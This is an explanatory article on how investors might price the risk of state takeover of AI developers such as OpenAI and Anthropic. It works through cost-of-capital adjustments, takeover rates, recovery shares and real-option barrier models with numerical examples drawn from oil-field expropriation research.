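# How investors price nationalization risk in AI developer valuations

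## What a state takeover could mean for an AI company's shareholders

Nationalization is when a government takes ownership of a private business. Governments have done it mostly to oil companies, mines, railways and banks. The idea of nationalizing the companies that build the most capable AI models had long circulated among AI safety researchers and in classified policy discussions. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, it reached a wider public in early 2026 through a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. By October, the journalist Ackerman (2026) was demanding it outright in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*.

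Anyone who buys shares in an AI company is paying for profits that will mostly come in the 2030s or later, if at all. Large profits probably require very powerful AI systems, which are also a likely reason for a government to step in. Investors therefore have to value the shares knowing that the state may intervene at about the time the company succeeds.

A takeover here means that a government acquires ownership or lasting control of a company. In a full nationalization, it acquires all of the ownership. Governments can also take measures short of a takeover, and some of those could cost shareholders as much.

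### What the state can do, and what shareholders keep

If the government buys the whole company, shareholders give up their shares for a payment and no longer have a stake in it, so what they end up with depends almost entirely on the price. Investors did not expect a fair price when Argentina announced in April 2012 that it would nationalize the oil company YPF, whose majority owner was the Spanish firm Repsol. Damodaran (2012), a finance professor at New York University, wrote at the time that YPF's shares, already down about half that year, fell another 21% in New York, and that Repsol stood to lose several billion dollars.

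A government can also take only part of the company, by force or by agreement. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has floated the idea that leading AI companies give US sovereign funds 5% of their equity, according to a Financial Times report cited in Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). In June 2026 President Trump said that the government may take direct stakes in AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) reports the same interest from Senator Bernie Sanders, who rarely agrees with Trump.

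OpenAI's investors valued the company at $852 billion in March 2026, so a donated 5% stake would be worth about $43 billion, and the existing shareholders would own 95% of the same business. They might still come out ahead. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) argues that a small public stake could work as political insurance, cheaper than punitive regulation or a forced break-up later. For shareholders to gain, the stake has to raise the value of the remaining shares by a little over 5%. That would be easy to achieve if investors seriously fear something worse, though a later government would not be obliged to honor the bargain.

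Government control without ownership is harder to value than outright seizure. The Cairo Review treats formal seizure as the most extreme of a wide range of measures, and sees the real contest as being over who has custody of a model, who may release it and who may use it. It expects the leading developers to end up somewhat like defense contractors, privately owned but subject to security clearances, mandatory reporting and government priority in a crisis. Shareholders could do quite well under that arrangement, since defense contractors make money. But the company could also be limited to selling its best model to government agencies, at a price the agencies choose. Shareholders would still formally own their shares, which might make it harder to claim compensation for the loss.

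A compulsory order is a legal command to supply, change or withhold a product, and it leaves ownership with the shareholders. In 2023 the Biden administration used the 1950 Defense Production Act to require developers of powerful models to report safety-test results and details of their large computing clusters. An order like that costs a company almost nothing. An order to reserve computing capacity for the military would cost more, because it would displace paying customers. If it had no end date, it would be hard to distinguish from a takeover.

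Bans and export restrictions affect shareholders through revenue and leave ownership unchanged. In 2026 the US government directed a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model, because it believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic argued that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. The damage from such a restriction could outlast it because customers remember it. The Cairo Review points out that each time Washington extends its leverage, open models, especially Chinese ones, become more attractive to people who do not want to risk being cut off.

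### How investors value cash that has not arrived

In course notes on valuation, Damodaran defines the value of an asset as the present value of the cash flows that investors expect from it. The calculation needs a forecast of cash, a growth rate for that cash and a cost of capital, which is the yearly return that investors require. The cost of capital turns future money into present money. At 10% a year, a dollar due in ten years is worth about 39 cents today, because 39 cents invested at 10% would grow to a dollar by then. For the years beyond the forecast, valuers use a shortcut:

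value = C / (r − g)

Here C is next year's cash, r is the cost of capital and g is the rate at which the cash grows each year after that, forever. The formula works only if r is larger than g.

In this definition, "expected" means that the forecast should be an average over all possible scenarios, weighted by probability, as FTI Consulting's *The Three C's of Country Risk in Valuation* explains. A forecast that assumes the company will stay in private hands covers only one scenario, so it is not an expected cash flow, and the valuer has to account for the other scenarios somewhere in the valuation.

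An AI developer's next few years add little or nothing to its value. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about fourteen times what it had been a year earlier, but the company still made an operating loss of over $8 billion, excluding one-time charges, according to Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*. PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic had used $126.8 billion of capital without yet generating any cumulative free cash flow, the cash left after costs and investment. Buyers focus on later years. A news report carried by Euronext tied the price of Anthropic's share offering to a revenue forecast of $190 to $200 billion for 2028. Damodaran looked further ahead and valued the company at $1.48 trillion. The Chinese financial site 金融界, in *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), reported that this value assumes revenue of nearly $1 trillion by 2036. His best case for that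 year was $1.5 trillion and his worst was $200 billion.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer loses $20 billion in cash in each of its first four years. In years five to ten it generates $20 billion, $50 billion, $90 billion, $130 billion, $170 billion and $200 billion, and its annual cash flow then grows by 3% a year. At a 10% cost of capital, the company is worth about $1.37 trillion today. Roughly 83% of that value comes from the years after year ten, while the first five years subtract about $51 billion. If the state took the company without payment at the end of year five, shareholders would have funded the early losses and received none of the cash generated after that year.

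Phalippou (2026) doubts that such calculations mean much, joking in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* that the difference between a $1 trillion and a $1.5 trillion valuation is probably a choice between 3% and 3.5% perpetual growth. That is an exaggeration. With a 10% cost of capital, the extra half point adds about 8% to the value of the distant years, and it would add 50% only if the cost of capital were 4.5%. Phalippou's broader complaint, that nobody can describe the AI industry five years from now, let alone in 2045, is harder to dismiss. An estimate of takeover risk adds a political guess to a commercial one.

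Khan (2026), in *Chasing New Frontiers*, a Morningstar analyst report, expects Anthropic to earn more than its cost of capital for the next ten years, and names the company's frontier research know-how among the main sources of that advantage. A government would want to control the same know-how, so some of what makes these companies attractive to investors also exposes them to a takeover.

### Takeover rate, recovery share and the kind of outcome

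Damodaran used a Venezuelan packaging company, Dominguez & Cia, to show a simple way to include nationalization risk in a valuation. He first valued its operations as if nationalization could not happen and got 483 million bolivars. He then assumed a 20% chance of nationalization, in which case owners would receive half of fair value. The adjusted value is 483 × 0.8 + (483 × 0.5) × 0.2, or about 435 million, a fall of 10%. He called the 20% "a complete guess" and preferred to avoid companies in such countries.

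His calculation contains two quantities that every argument about AI developers also needs. One is the chance of takeover. He used a single overall probability, but a takeover rate is more useful for a company whose value lies decades ahead. This rate is the chance that a takeover happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. At 2% a year, the chance of a takeover is about 18% within ten years and about 33% within twenty.

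The other quantity is the recovery share, the fraction of a holding's value that shareholders recover in a takeover. Damodaran set it at one half. If the state takes control but shareholders keep their shares, the recovery share is what the shares are worth afterwards plus any payment, as a fraction of their earlier value. If it is 100%, the takeover rate hardly affects the valuation.

The Venezuelan example assumes that nationalization is equally likely whether the company flourishes or fails. Whether that assumption holds is a third consideration, and for AI it may be the most important. Suppose an AI developer has two equally likely futures, and is worth $2,000 billion in one and $200 billion in the other. With no takeover risk, and ignoring discounting, it is worth the average, $1,100 billion. Now add an overall takeover chance of 20% and a recovery share of one half, and vary only the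 future in which the takeover happens.

| When takeover can happen | Chance if the company thrives | Chance if it struggles | Value today | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In either future | 20% | 20% | $990 billion | 10% |
| Only if it thrives | 40% | 0% | $900 billion | 18% |
| Only if it struggles | 0% | 40% | $1,080 billion | 2% |

The overall odds and the recovery share are the same in every row, but the loss in the worst row is ten times the loss in the mildest. A takeover triggered by a company's AI passing some level of power belongs in the middle row because it falls on the most successful companies. The Cairo Review puts such a capability threshold first among the events that could move Washington toward harder control.

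Takeovers of struggling companies can even help shareholders. Damodaran noted in 2012 that the prospect of a bailout can raise the value of a company that the state considers too important to fail. In the example, if the government paid $300 billion for the struggling company when it was worth only $200 billion, the company would be worth $1,120 billion today, more than if no takeover were possible. Kalash worries about this prospect on taxpayers' behalf and wants any public stake to come with a promise that rescue won't be automatic.

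### Who holds the shares

A state takeover would not hurt all investors in AI developers equally. Venture and growth funds are the simplest case, because they gain only if the shares do. Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia led the May 2026 round in which Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, became known for an essay predicting that the US government would take charge of the most advanced AI work, yet his fund, Situational Awareness LP, also invested in the round.

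Cloud and chip companies that invest in AI developers also sell to them. Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI's March 2026 round, and Nvidia and SoftBank committed $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Amazon and Google are also Anthropic's largest shareholders and, according to PitchBook, its largest revenue counterparties. The memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix have invested in Anthropic too. A state that took over a developer would still need computing power and chips, so these companies might lose money on their shares but keep their sales, while a venture fund would have no such sales to offset its losses.

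The sovereign funds GIC and Temasek of Singapore and MGX of Abu Dhabi all joined Anthropic's round, and MGX also invested in OpenAI. A US takeover on bad terms would take property from friendly governments, which could object in ways that a private fund cannot. That might slightly raise the recovery share, at least for those funds.

The general public is the newest group of shareholders. Axios' *OpenAI opens the door to individual investors* (2026) reported that OpenAI's March round took in $3 billion from individual investors. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also supplies Anthropic with computing capacity, listed in June at a record $1.77 trillion (Gerut, 2026), and Anthropic listed in November. Small shareholders vote in elections, so a government might hesitate to wipe out their savings.

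There are four competing views of how investors should treat the risk of a state takeover. The cost-of-capital view is that it resembles the political risk of investing in an unstable country, so investors should demand a higher yearly return. The option view is that the state holds a real option, meaning the right but not the obligation to make a business decision later, and will take the company once it is worth taking. The donation view is that some people fund AI developers almost as a gift and may accept a return capped at a multiple of their investment, so takeover risk is secondary to them. The compensation view is that the loss is small, because the US Constitution's Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property, and because a state that needs these companies will tend to support them.

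## The view that takeover risk belongs in the cost of capital

The cost-of-capital view treats takeover as a danger that an AI developer faces every year. The best argument for this view is that nobody knows much about when a takeover might happen. A war, an election, the theft of a model by a foreign power or another quarrel like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic could prompt one, and none of these depends on the company's business plan. An investor who cannot say whether 2029 is more dangerous than 2033 has no good reason to give the two years different odds. A yearly rate also accounts for timing, which matters because a takeover in 2027 would cost shareholders much more than one in 2050. The result is a single number added to the discount rate, which an analyst can compare with the premiums investors already use for Brazil or China.

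### From a yearly danger to a price

Take first a company that faces no takeover risk, with shares worth V. Over the next year, its investors receive C in cash. The shares also rise in value by g × V, because a year from now it will be the same business with every future cash flow larger by the fraction g. Investors will hold the shares at this price if the cash and the rise together give them the return they require, r × V:

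r V = C + g V

Solving for V gives C / (r − g), the usual shortcut for valuing distant cash.

Now add a takeover rate, λ, and a recovery share, φ. If the state steps in during the year, shareholders lose the fraction 1 − φ of their holding. That happens with probability λ, so the loss they should expect over the year is λ(1 − φ)V, and it comes out of their return:

r V = C + g V − λ(1 − φ) V

Moving every term with V to the left gives V × (r − g + λ(1 − φ)) = C, and therefore

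V = C / (r − g + λ(1 − φ))

So a steady takeover risk has the same effect on value as an increase of λ(1 − φ) in the cost of capital.

Suppose a company will generate $30 billion in cash next year, its cost of capital is 12% and its cash grows by 9% a year. Without takeover risk it is worth 30 / 0.03, or $1,000 billion. If the takeover rate is 2% a year and investors would recover half their shares' value, the risk adds 2% × 0.5, or one percentage point, to the denominator. The value falls by 25%, to $750 billion. This assumes that the loss in a takeover is based on the share value at the start of the year. If it were based on the value at the end, after a year's growth, the fall would be nearly 27%. For a slower-growing company, whose cost of capital exceeds its growth rate by 8 percentage points, the same risk raises the denominator from 8% to 9% and lowers the value by 11%.

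Fast-growing companies lose more value to takeover risk because more of their value comes from distant cash flows. When r − g is 3%, the average dollar of today's value comes from cash more than thirty years away, and the company must avoid a takeover until then. When r − g is 8%, that average is about thirteen years.

No company can grow at 9% forever, since it would eventually outgrow the world economy, so the 25% figure is somewhat artificial. A more realistic case is the hypothetical developer that loses money for four years and is worth about $1.37 trillion without takeover risk. The same takeover risk lowers its value by 18%, to about $1.12 trillion. A mature company with the same 10% cost of capital and 3% long-run growth would lose 12.5%, and the difference comes entirely from the ten years of waiting.

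A constant rate also makes a takeover certain eventually. The slower company still loses only 11%, because shareholders have collected most of the value before most of the possible takeover dates. This makes it harder to use a single overall probability, as Damodaran did with his 20% for the Venezuelan packaging company, because his method deducts the loss as if the takeover happened today. To match the formula when shareholders recover half of the value, he would need a probability of 22% for the slower company and 50% for the faster one, although both face the same risk each year.

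### Cutting the cash flows or raising the rate

Damodaran, writing about the Saudi oil company Aramco in late 2019, argued against putting this kind of risk in the discount rate. His *Regime Change and Value* separates the ordinary risk of a going concern, such as cash flows in year three differing from the forecast, from truncation risk, which is the chance that the cash flows end before then. He argued that analysts who raise the discount rate for truncation risk contradict themselves, because they still forecast cash flows that continue forever. He also complained that they tend to make up the size of the increase. He instead valued Aramco at about $1.65 trillion as if the Saudi regime were permanent, then took off about 10% for the possibility that it was not.

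The complaint about invented increases is fair. The charge of contradiction is weaker, because an increase that starts from an explicit probability gives the same answer as a cut in the cash flows. Bekaert, Harvey and colleagues (2015), in *Political Risk and International Valuation*, show this for a single payment. Let p be the chance that a political event wipes the payment out. Then

CF × (1 − p) / (1 + r) = CF / ((1 + r)(1 + s)), where s = 1 / (1 − p) − 1

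Here CF is the payment if nothing goes wrong, and s is the addition to the discount rate. For example, if $100 is due in a year, the cost of capital is 12% and there is a 2% chance of losing everything, reducing the cash flow by the expected loss gives 98 / 1.12, or $87.50. Raising the discount rate gives the same value, because s is 2.04%, which compounds with the 12% to make 14.29%, and 100 / 1.1429 is $87.50. Adding two points to the 12% would give $87.72, which is slightly too high.

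Bekaert and colleagues point out that a company with complete political-risk insurance should forecast its cash flows as if it faced no political risk, subtract the yearly premium and discount at the normal rate. In the $750 billion example, a fair premium equals the expected loss, which is 1% of the holding, or $7.5 billion in the first year. Subtracting that from the $30 billion of cash leaves $22.5 billion, and dividing by 0.03 gives $750 billion.

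So the two camps can always agree on the price, but they disagree about how much the valuer has to reveal. *Accounting for Sovereign Risk When Investing in Emerging Markets*, an article on corporate investment abroad, objects that a higher discount rate hides the assumptions about expropriation behind it. An extra percentage point could mean a 2% takeover rate with half of the value recovered, a 1% rate with nothing recovered, or a 5% rate with four fifths recovered. An investor who thinks a takeover is more likely but would be well compensated might use the same discount rate as one who thinks it is less likely but would bring no compensation, and they would never find out that they disagree.

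Defenders of a higher discount rate mostly appeal to convenience. One reader who replied to Damodaran in 2012 preferred requiring a high return for risks such as nationalization because it worked reasonably well for filtering investments. That seems right for an investor who only has to decide what to reject, but it is less useful for someone who has to put a price on Anthropic.

### Counting the same danger twice

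Analysts can easily count takeover risk twice, because it can go in either the forecast or the discount rate. If one analyst lowers the forecast to account for takeover and a colleague then adds a percentage point to the discount rate for the same risk, the $1,000 billion company comes out at about $600 billion instead of $750 billion.

The less obvious mistake is to measure takeover risk with a number that also includes other risks. Analysts usually use the sovereign spread, the extra yield a foreign government pays on its dollar bonds compared with the US Treasury. The spread reflects politics, but also the local economy, worldwide credit conditions and how easily the bonds trade. If an analyst's forecast already allows for a weak economy and the discount rate already allows for world markets, adding the whole spread counts those risks twice.

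Courts and arbitrators also have to choose whether to count takeover risk in the discount rate when they decide what a government owes for property it has taken. Wolters Kluwer's *The Venezuela Awards* describes how the tribunal in the OI European case included expropriation risk in the country risk premium, using Damodaran's data, because that was normal practice in finance. The claimant's expert had tried to remove that risk. Including it is circular, because a state with a reputation for seizing companies then pays less for the next one. Suppose a court valued the $1,000 billion company with one extra point in the discount rate and awarded $750 billion. At a takeover rate of 2%, the prospect of that award would lower the share value today to $900 billion, even if the court believed the award was fair.

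### When a takeover risk earns an extra premium

The term λ(1 − φ) is an expected loss, and investors need to be paid for it just to break even on average. In the standard view, whether they can also demand extra return for the uncertainty depends on diversification. A diversified investor loses little if one company loses half its value for reasons that affect no other company. Competition among such investors pushes the share price to a level that covers the expected loss and no more. If the loss tends to come when the rest of the portfolio is also falling, diversification does not help, and investors want a higher return. Butler and Joaquin analyzed political risk in foreign investment in these terms in 1998.

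Takeover risk lowers the price even when investors can diversify it away. In the example, a fully diversifiable takeover risk lowers the valuation by 25%. If the risk were not diversifiable, and investors wanted another half a percentage point a year for bearing it, the denominator would be 4.5% and the loss would be a third.

Bekaert and colleagues tested whether investors earn such a premium for political risk in emerging markets. Using returns from 1998 to 2013, they built portfolios that bought the stock markets of the countries with the most political risk and bet against those with the least, then checked whether the returns were higher than exposure to global market factors would explain. The unexplained return was positive in every version, but mostly too noisy to distinguish from zero. The riskier countries were also less sensitive to the world market than the safer ones. They called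 the evidence mixed, conceded that their test might be too weak to detect a premium, and went on to account for political risk in the cash flows.

This result probably does not apply to American AI developers. Bekaert and colleagues suggest that political uncertainty in a country with a major stock market, such as the US, may well be a risk that investors cannot diversify away. A takeover of one leading developer would probably hurt the share prices of the others, and anyone with an ordinary index fund owns Amazon, Google and Nvidia, which have invested in these companies and sell to them. The size of the premium depends partly on what sets off the takeover. A takeover during a war would coincide with losses almost everywhere, but if the takeover came because AI had become enormously productive, the other companies in the portfolio might be having a very good year. Investors would then demand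 little or no extra premium, because the loss would come when they could best afford it.

### Measuring the premium for whole countries

Damodaran has published a country risk premium for most of the world every six months for almost three decades. Advisorpedia's *Global Investing After the Backlash Against Globalization* (2026), a repost of his text, sets out the steps. He starts with the extra return that investors expect from a mature stock market over safe bonds, which he put at 4.23% at the start of 2026. He converts each government's credit rating into a default spread, the extra yield that lenders typically want from a borrower with that rating. He then scales the spread up, because shares are riskier than bonds, and adds the result to the 4.23%. A copy of his January table on the Italian auction site Astegiudiziarie.it includes these figures:

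| Country | Default spread | Country risk premium | Total premium for shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.00% | 0.00% | 4.23% |
| China | 0.60% | 0.91% | 5.14% |
| Brazil | 2.13% | 3.24% | 7.47% |
| Burkina Faso | 6.37% | 9.71% | 13.94% |

The scaling factor is about 1.5 throughout, so the one-point charge in the AI example is close to what Damodaran adds for a share in China, although his number covers many risks besides nationalization.

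Bekaert and colleagues tried to isolate the political part of the spreads on dollar bonds issued by 43 emerging-market governments, using monthly data from 1994 to 2013. They based their main estimates on the 20 governments with the longest records. They used a regression to estimate how much of the variation in spreads each of several factors explained: the yield on risky US corporate bonds, the ease of trading each government's bonds, the volatility of those bonds, the local economy and a political risk rating compiled by analysts. Together with the bonds' maturity, these factors explained 70% of the variation. The political rating accounted for between 17% and 34% of the explained part, depending on how the researchers divided up overlapping influences.

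For each country, they multiplied the actual spread by the share of the predicted spread that came from the political rating, and called the result a political risk spread. It was about 0.8 percentage points for countries near the safe end of their sample and 3.4 points near the risky end. If investors would recover nothing, those spreads imply a yearly chance of a political loss of 0.7% and 3.2%. A broader version of the spread, which also includes the damage politics does to the economy and the bond market, was about 50% larger.

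By their calculations, an analyst who used the whole sovereign spread would overstate the cost of capital by two to four points. That is a serious error for a typical factory project abroad, and for the fast-growing company in the example, where r − g is 3%, an overstatement of two points would reduce the estimated value by 40%.

### Why the country numbers do not fit a few US companies

These estimates are much more useful for checking whether a guess about AI is reasonable than for making the guess. For example, an expected loss of one percentage point a year would mean that an American AI developer carries slightly more political risk than the safest emerging markets, which sounds plausible.

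The most basic obstacle is that the US is the benchmark for measuring country risk. Bekaert and colleagues measure bond spreads against US Treasuries and political ratings against the American rating, so the US has a political risk spread of zero by construction. Damodaran now gives the US a small spread, 0.23%, because Moody's downgraded its credit rating in 2025. But that spread reflects the chance that the Treasury fails to pay its bondholders. He warns that ratings track default almost exclusively, and gives Saudi Arabia as an example of a country with little default risk and a lot of political risk. The US could likewise take over an AI developer without defaulting on its debt.

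The link between bond spreads and takeover risk is also weaker in the United States. Bekaert and colleagues justify using bond spreads partly by arguing that a government's willingness to repay foreign lenders goes along with its attitude to foreign companies. But a US government takeover of an AI developer would mostly be about security, and the owners would mostly be American.

A country premium also applies to every company in the country. If investors added one point to the discount rate for all US shares, they would lower the valuations of restaurant chains because of a risk that concerns perhaps five or six companies. Adding a political risk spread to the discount rate works only if the investment pays out about as evenly as a bond, and the researchers recommend adjusting the cash flows directly when it doesn't. An AI developer that loses money for years and then earns a fortune is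 a fairly extreme case of uneven payouts.

Damodaran's Aramco slides give some support to the cost-of-capital view. He argues that companies in democracies face constant but smaller uncertainty, because voters change their minds and new governments change the rules, and that this uncertainty does belong in the discount rate. His argument fits repeated changes in licensing, export rules and compulsory orders better than an outright takeover. Pricing the takeover itself still requires choosing λ and φ. The remaining option is to infer the rate from price movements, which requires share prices that react to political news.

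### A constant rate and a successful company

The main objection to the formula is that it keeps the takeover rate λ constant however well the company does, although a takeover triggered by a developer's capabilities would be most likely to happen to the most successful companies. The formula assigns the same 2% annual risk to a developer whose models disappoint as to one whose models can run a military campaign.

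The error can be large even if the average takeover rate is right. Suppose a developer will generate $30 billion next year, its cost of capital is 12%, and it is equally likely to grow at 9% a year or not at all. Without takeover risk, those two futures are worth $1,000 billion and $250 billion, so the company is worth $625 billion. With a takeover rate of 2% in both futures and a recovery share of one half, it is worth about $490 billion, or 22% less than without takeover risk. If the rate is instead 4% in the future with growth and zero in the other, the average is still 2%, but the company is worth $425 billion, or 32% less than without takeover risk.

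An analyst can fix the formula by giving each future its own rate, as in this example. This works when there are two futures that the analyst can describe in advance. But a real company's value changes every month, and a government can wait and decide later whether to take it over, so no single addition to the discount rate is right for every path the company might take. Option models deal with this by letting the state choose when to take over.

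## The view that the state holds an option on a successful AI company

An option is a right, but not a duty, to buy or sell something at an agreed price, called the strike price. A call option is a right to buy. Someone with a call option on a share at a strike price of $100 will use it if the share rises to $150, but not if it falls to $60. The owner gains from a large rise and loses no more from a large fall than from a small one, so an option is worth more when the share price moves around a lot. The owner of an American-style option can use it at any time before it expires, and has to decide when, because using it today gives up the chance to use it later, when the share price may be higher.

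Real options apply the idea of an option to business decisions. A mining company that owns a deposit, for example, can dig now or wait for a better metal price. The economist Stewart Myers first defined real options in 1977, according to Alexander and Chen's *Model Risk in Real Option Valuation* (2018).

On the option view, the government holds a call option on every leading AI developer. The option comes from its power to make laws, and the shareholders, who bear the loss if the government exercises it, received nothing for granting it. The strike price consists of the compensation, the legal fight, the political damage, the difficulty of running the company afterwards, and the taxes a private owner would have paid. The government takes over when the company is worth enough to cover all of this, and leaves a struggling company alone.

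### Models built for oil fields

Economists developed these models for foreign-owned mines and oil fields, mostly in countries where no court could stop a seizure. An early one is Mahajan's *Pricing Expropriation Risk* (1990). According to Di Corato's *Profit Sharing under the Threat of Nationalization* (2010), Mahajan gave the government an option to expropriate and valued the risk with the contingent-claims method, which prices a risky payoff by comparing it with traded assets that carry the same risk. Mahajan used a very simple model of uncertainty so that the solution could be written as a formula.

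In 1997, Ephraim Clark modeled expropriation as an event that arrives at random at a constant rate, the assumption behind adding λ(1 − φ) to the cost of capital. In *Pricing the Cost of Expropriation Risk* (2003), Clark instead modeled the government's decision as an American-style call option. The cost to the company is then the price of an insurance policy that would repay all its losses from a takeover. That price rises with the company's value, because a more valuable company is a more tempting target. According to Restrepo, Correia and colleagues (2014), in *Expropriation Risk, Investment Decisions and Economic Sectors*, Clark also let both the value of the business and the government's cost of expropriating it vary randomly over time. That seems realistic for AI, since one serious accident could make a takeover much easier politically.

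Schwartz and Trolle (2008), in *Pricing expropriation risk in natural resource contracts*, modeled an invented oil field that produces 10 million barrels a year for ten years. The company spends $10 to pump a barrel, while a state-run company would spend $15. The government collects 60% of the profit in tax. It can seize the field in any month, but it must then pay the company $50 million for each remaining year and suffers $1 billion of damage to its reputation with other investors.

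The government's temptation to seize the field depends on the oil price, as a simplified calculation with a constant price and no discounting shows. At $78 a barrel, the government gets $40.80 a barrel from taxes and would get $63 from ownership. The extra $22.20 comes to $222 million a year, or $172 million after the yearly compensation. That would cover the $1 billion in reputational damage in about six years, so a seizure pays if the field will last longer than that. At $41, the extra income after compensation is only about $25 million a year, and the government would never recover the $1 billion. At $11, which is below the state company's costs, the government would lose money on every barrel.

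Schwartz and Trolle fitted a much more realistic model of oil prices to market data and simulated 10,000 price paths from each of three dates.

| Date | Oil price | Value to the company, no threat | Value with the threat | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1990 | $41.26 | $372 million | $371 million | 0.3% |
| December 1998 | $10.62 | $198 million | $198 million | 0.1% |
| April 2006 | $78.03 | $1,978 million | $993 million | 50% |

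The field, the contract and the government are the same in every row, yet the loss ranges from almost nothing to half the value. No single addition to the discount rate could produce all three results. Oil was expensive in October 1990, during the crisis that followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, but futures prices implied that it would soon be cheaper. A government gains little from seizing a field at the top of a brief price spike. By the same logic, an AI developer with one spectacular year should be in less danger of nationalization than one whose lead looks permanent.

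In the April 2006 case, the company loses $985 million and the government gains only $159 million. The other $825 million or so is lost to higher production costs and damaged reputation. Schwartz and Trolle point out that oil companies would foresee this and bid less for the field, so the government would bear the loss. They conclude that a government would do better to commit to never seizing the field, if it could do so credibly. The equivalent for AI would be scarcer funding, because investors would pay less for shares in the country's developers.

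Their model also implies that if seizing the company would do little damage to the government's reputation, the company is best off with a tax rate of around 70%, because a government that already receives most of the profit has little reason to take the rest. Engel and Fischer reach a related result in *Optimal Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation*, where the best contract caps the company's revenue, which works much like a capped return.

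History gives the oil models some support. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, in *Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector*, found that governments around the world were more likely to nationalize between 1960 and 2002 when oil prices were high. Stroebel and van Benthem, in *Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation*, used data on 2,468 oil agreements and found that the timing of seizures fitted their model of a government weighing costs and benefits. But Guriev and colleagues also found that nationalization was more likely where political institutions were weak. American institutions are stronger than those of most countries that seized oil fields, so AI nationalizations may follow the same pattern but be rarer.

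### A share that stops at a barrier

An ordinary share is a claim on whatever the company turns out to be worth. If the state will take over any developer whose AI passes some level of capability, and that level corresponds roughly to some company value, a share is a claim on the company only up to that value, and beyond it shareholders get compensation instead.

Di Corato's model gives a formula for such a claim. Let V be what the company would be worth if takeovers were impossible, and B the barrier, meaning the value at which the state steps in. If the state pays nothing, the shares are worth

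V − B × (V / B)^β

The exponent β is greater than 1 and depends on the company's growth, the discount rate and the volatility, which measures how much the company's value moves in a typical year. The term (V / B)^β is the value today of one dollar received when the company's value reaches the barrier. Multiplying it by B gives the present value of everything shareholders forfeit.

With β = 2 and a barrier of $4 trillion, the shares are worth $750 billion if the company would be worth $1 trillion without takeover risk. At $2 trillion they are worth $1 trillion, and at $3 trillion they are back to $750 billion. Above $2 trillion, good news about the business lowers the value of the shares because it brings the takeover closer. Partial compensation greatly weakens this effect. If shareholders recover half of the company's value at the barrier, the shares are worth $875 billion, $1.5 trillion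 and $1.875 trillion at the same three points, so they keep rising, but more and more slowly.

The state also has to choose the barrier, the company value at which it takes over. It may do better to wait past the point where the gain covers the cost, because a takeover is hard to undo and the company's success may be temporary. If the state collects nothing from the company beforehand, the best barrier in Di Corato's model is β / (β − 1) times the cost of the takeover. With β = 2, the state waits until the company is worth twice that cost.

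This waiting makes the effect of uncertainty less obvious than it first appears. With a fixed barrier, a more volatile company is more likely to hit it. But a more volatile company also gives the state more reason to wait, which raises the barrier. Here are both effects for a takeover that costs the state $2 trillion and leaves shareholders with nothing, using Di Corato's discount rate of 10% and growth of 2.5%:

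| Volatility | Barrier | Loss if the company is worth $1 trillion | Loss if it is worth $3 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $3.8 trillion | 23% | 77% |
| 40% | $5.9 trillion | 40% | 71% |

For the $1 trillion company, which is far from the barrier, doubling the volatility nearly doubles the loss. For the $3 trillion company, which is close to the barrier, doubling the volatility raises the barrier and so slightly reduces the loss. Schwartz and Trolle also found that more volatility could reduce the company's loss when oil prices were high.

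Restrepo and colleagues modelled a whole business, including its owners' right to close it if it fails. Without a takeover threat, raising the volatility from 5% to 65% increased the company's value from 11.3 to 13.7 times its initial yearly cash flow. People who fund start-ups tend to like uncertainty for the same reason, since they can lose only what they invest but their gains have no limit. With the threat, the same increase in volatility cut the value from 8.9 to 3.3, because the state took the largest gains. At the central volatility of 25%, the threat removed 51% of the company's value, even though the state promised to pay half of what the business had been worth at the start. Shareholders lost this much because the payment was fixed and the state took over only after the business had become worth far more than that sum.

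The barrier formula can also be used to check Kalash's suggestion that a small public stake could work as cheap political insurance. Suppose shareholders donate 5% of the company to the state. The state then gains less from a takeover, and the barrier rises by about 5%. In the 20% volatility case, the value held by the original shareholders of the $1 trillion company would fall from $774 billion to $747 billion, because the donation costs more than the extra safety is worth. For the $3 trillion company, it would rise from $691 billion to $778 billion. A donated stake therefore makes sense for a company that expects a takeover fairly soon. The calculation leaves out any goodwill the gift might create, which could matter more than these gains and losses.

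### Three outcomes for an AI company

The option view is alarming for investors in AI developers because these companies have a wider range of possible values than oil fields. Suppose a developer will be worth $0.2 trillion (40% probability), $2 trillion (50%), or $20 trillion (10%) in five years. The average is $3.08 trillion, or about $1.53 trillion today at a 15% cost of capital. Almost two thirds of that average comes from the 10% chance of reaching $20 trillion.

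Suppose that the government takes over the company in half of the $20 trillion outcomes and pays shareholders $4 trillion, a recovery share of 20%. The overall chance of a takeover is only 5%. The table compares this case with takeovers in other outcomes that have the same overall chance and recovery share.

| Where the 5% chance falls | Average in five years | Value today | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
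| No takeover | $3.08 trillion | $1.53 trillion | none |
| On the $20 trillion outcome | $2.28 trillion | $1.13 trillion | 26% |
| Evenly on all outcomes | $2.96 trillion | $1.47 trillion | 4% |
| On the $2 trillion outcome | $3.00 trillion | $1.49 trillion | 3% |

The expected loss, as a share of the company's average value, is the chance of a takeover, times the fraction that shareholders do not recover, times the ratio of the company's value when the state takes it to its average value. The first two numbers multiply to 4% in every case. The third is 1 when a takeover is equally likely in every outcome, and about 6.5 when it happens only in the best outcome, where the company is worth $20 trillion compared with an average of $3.08 trillion.

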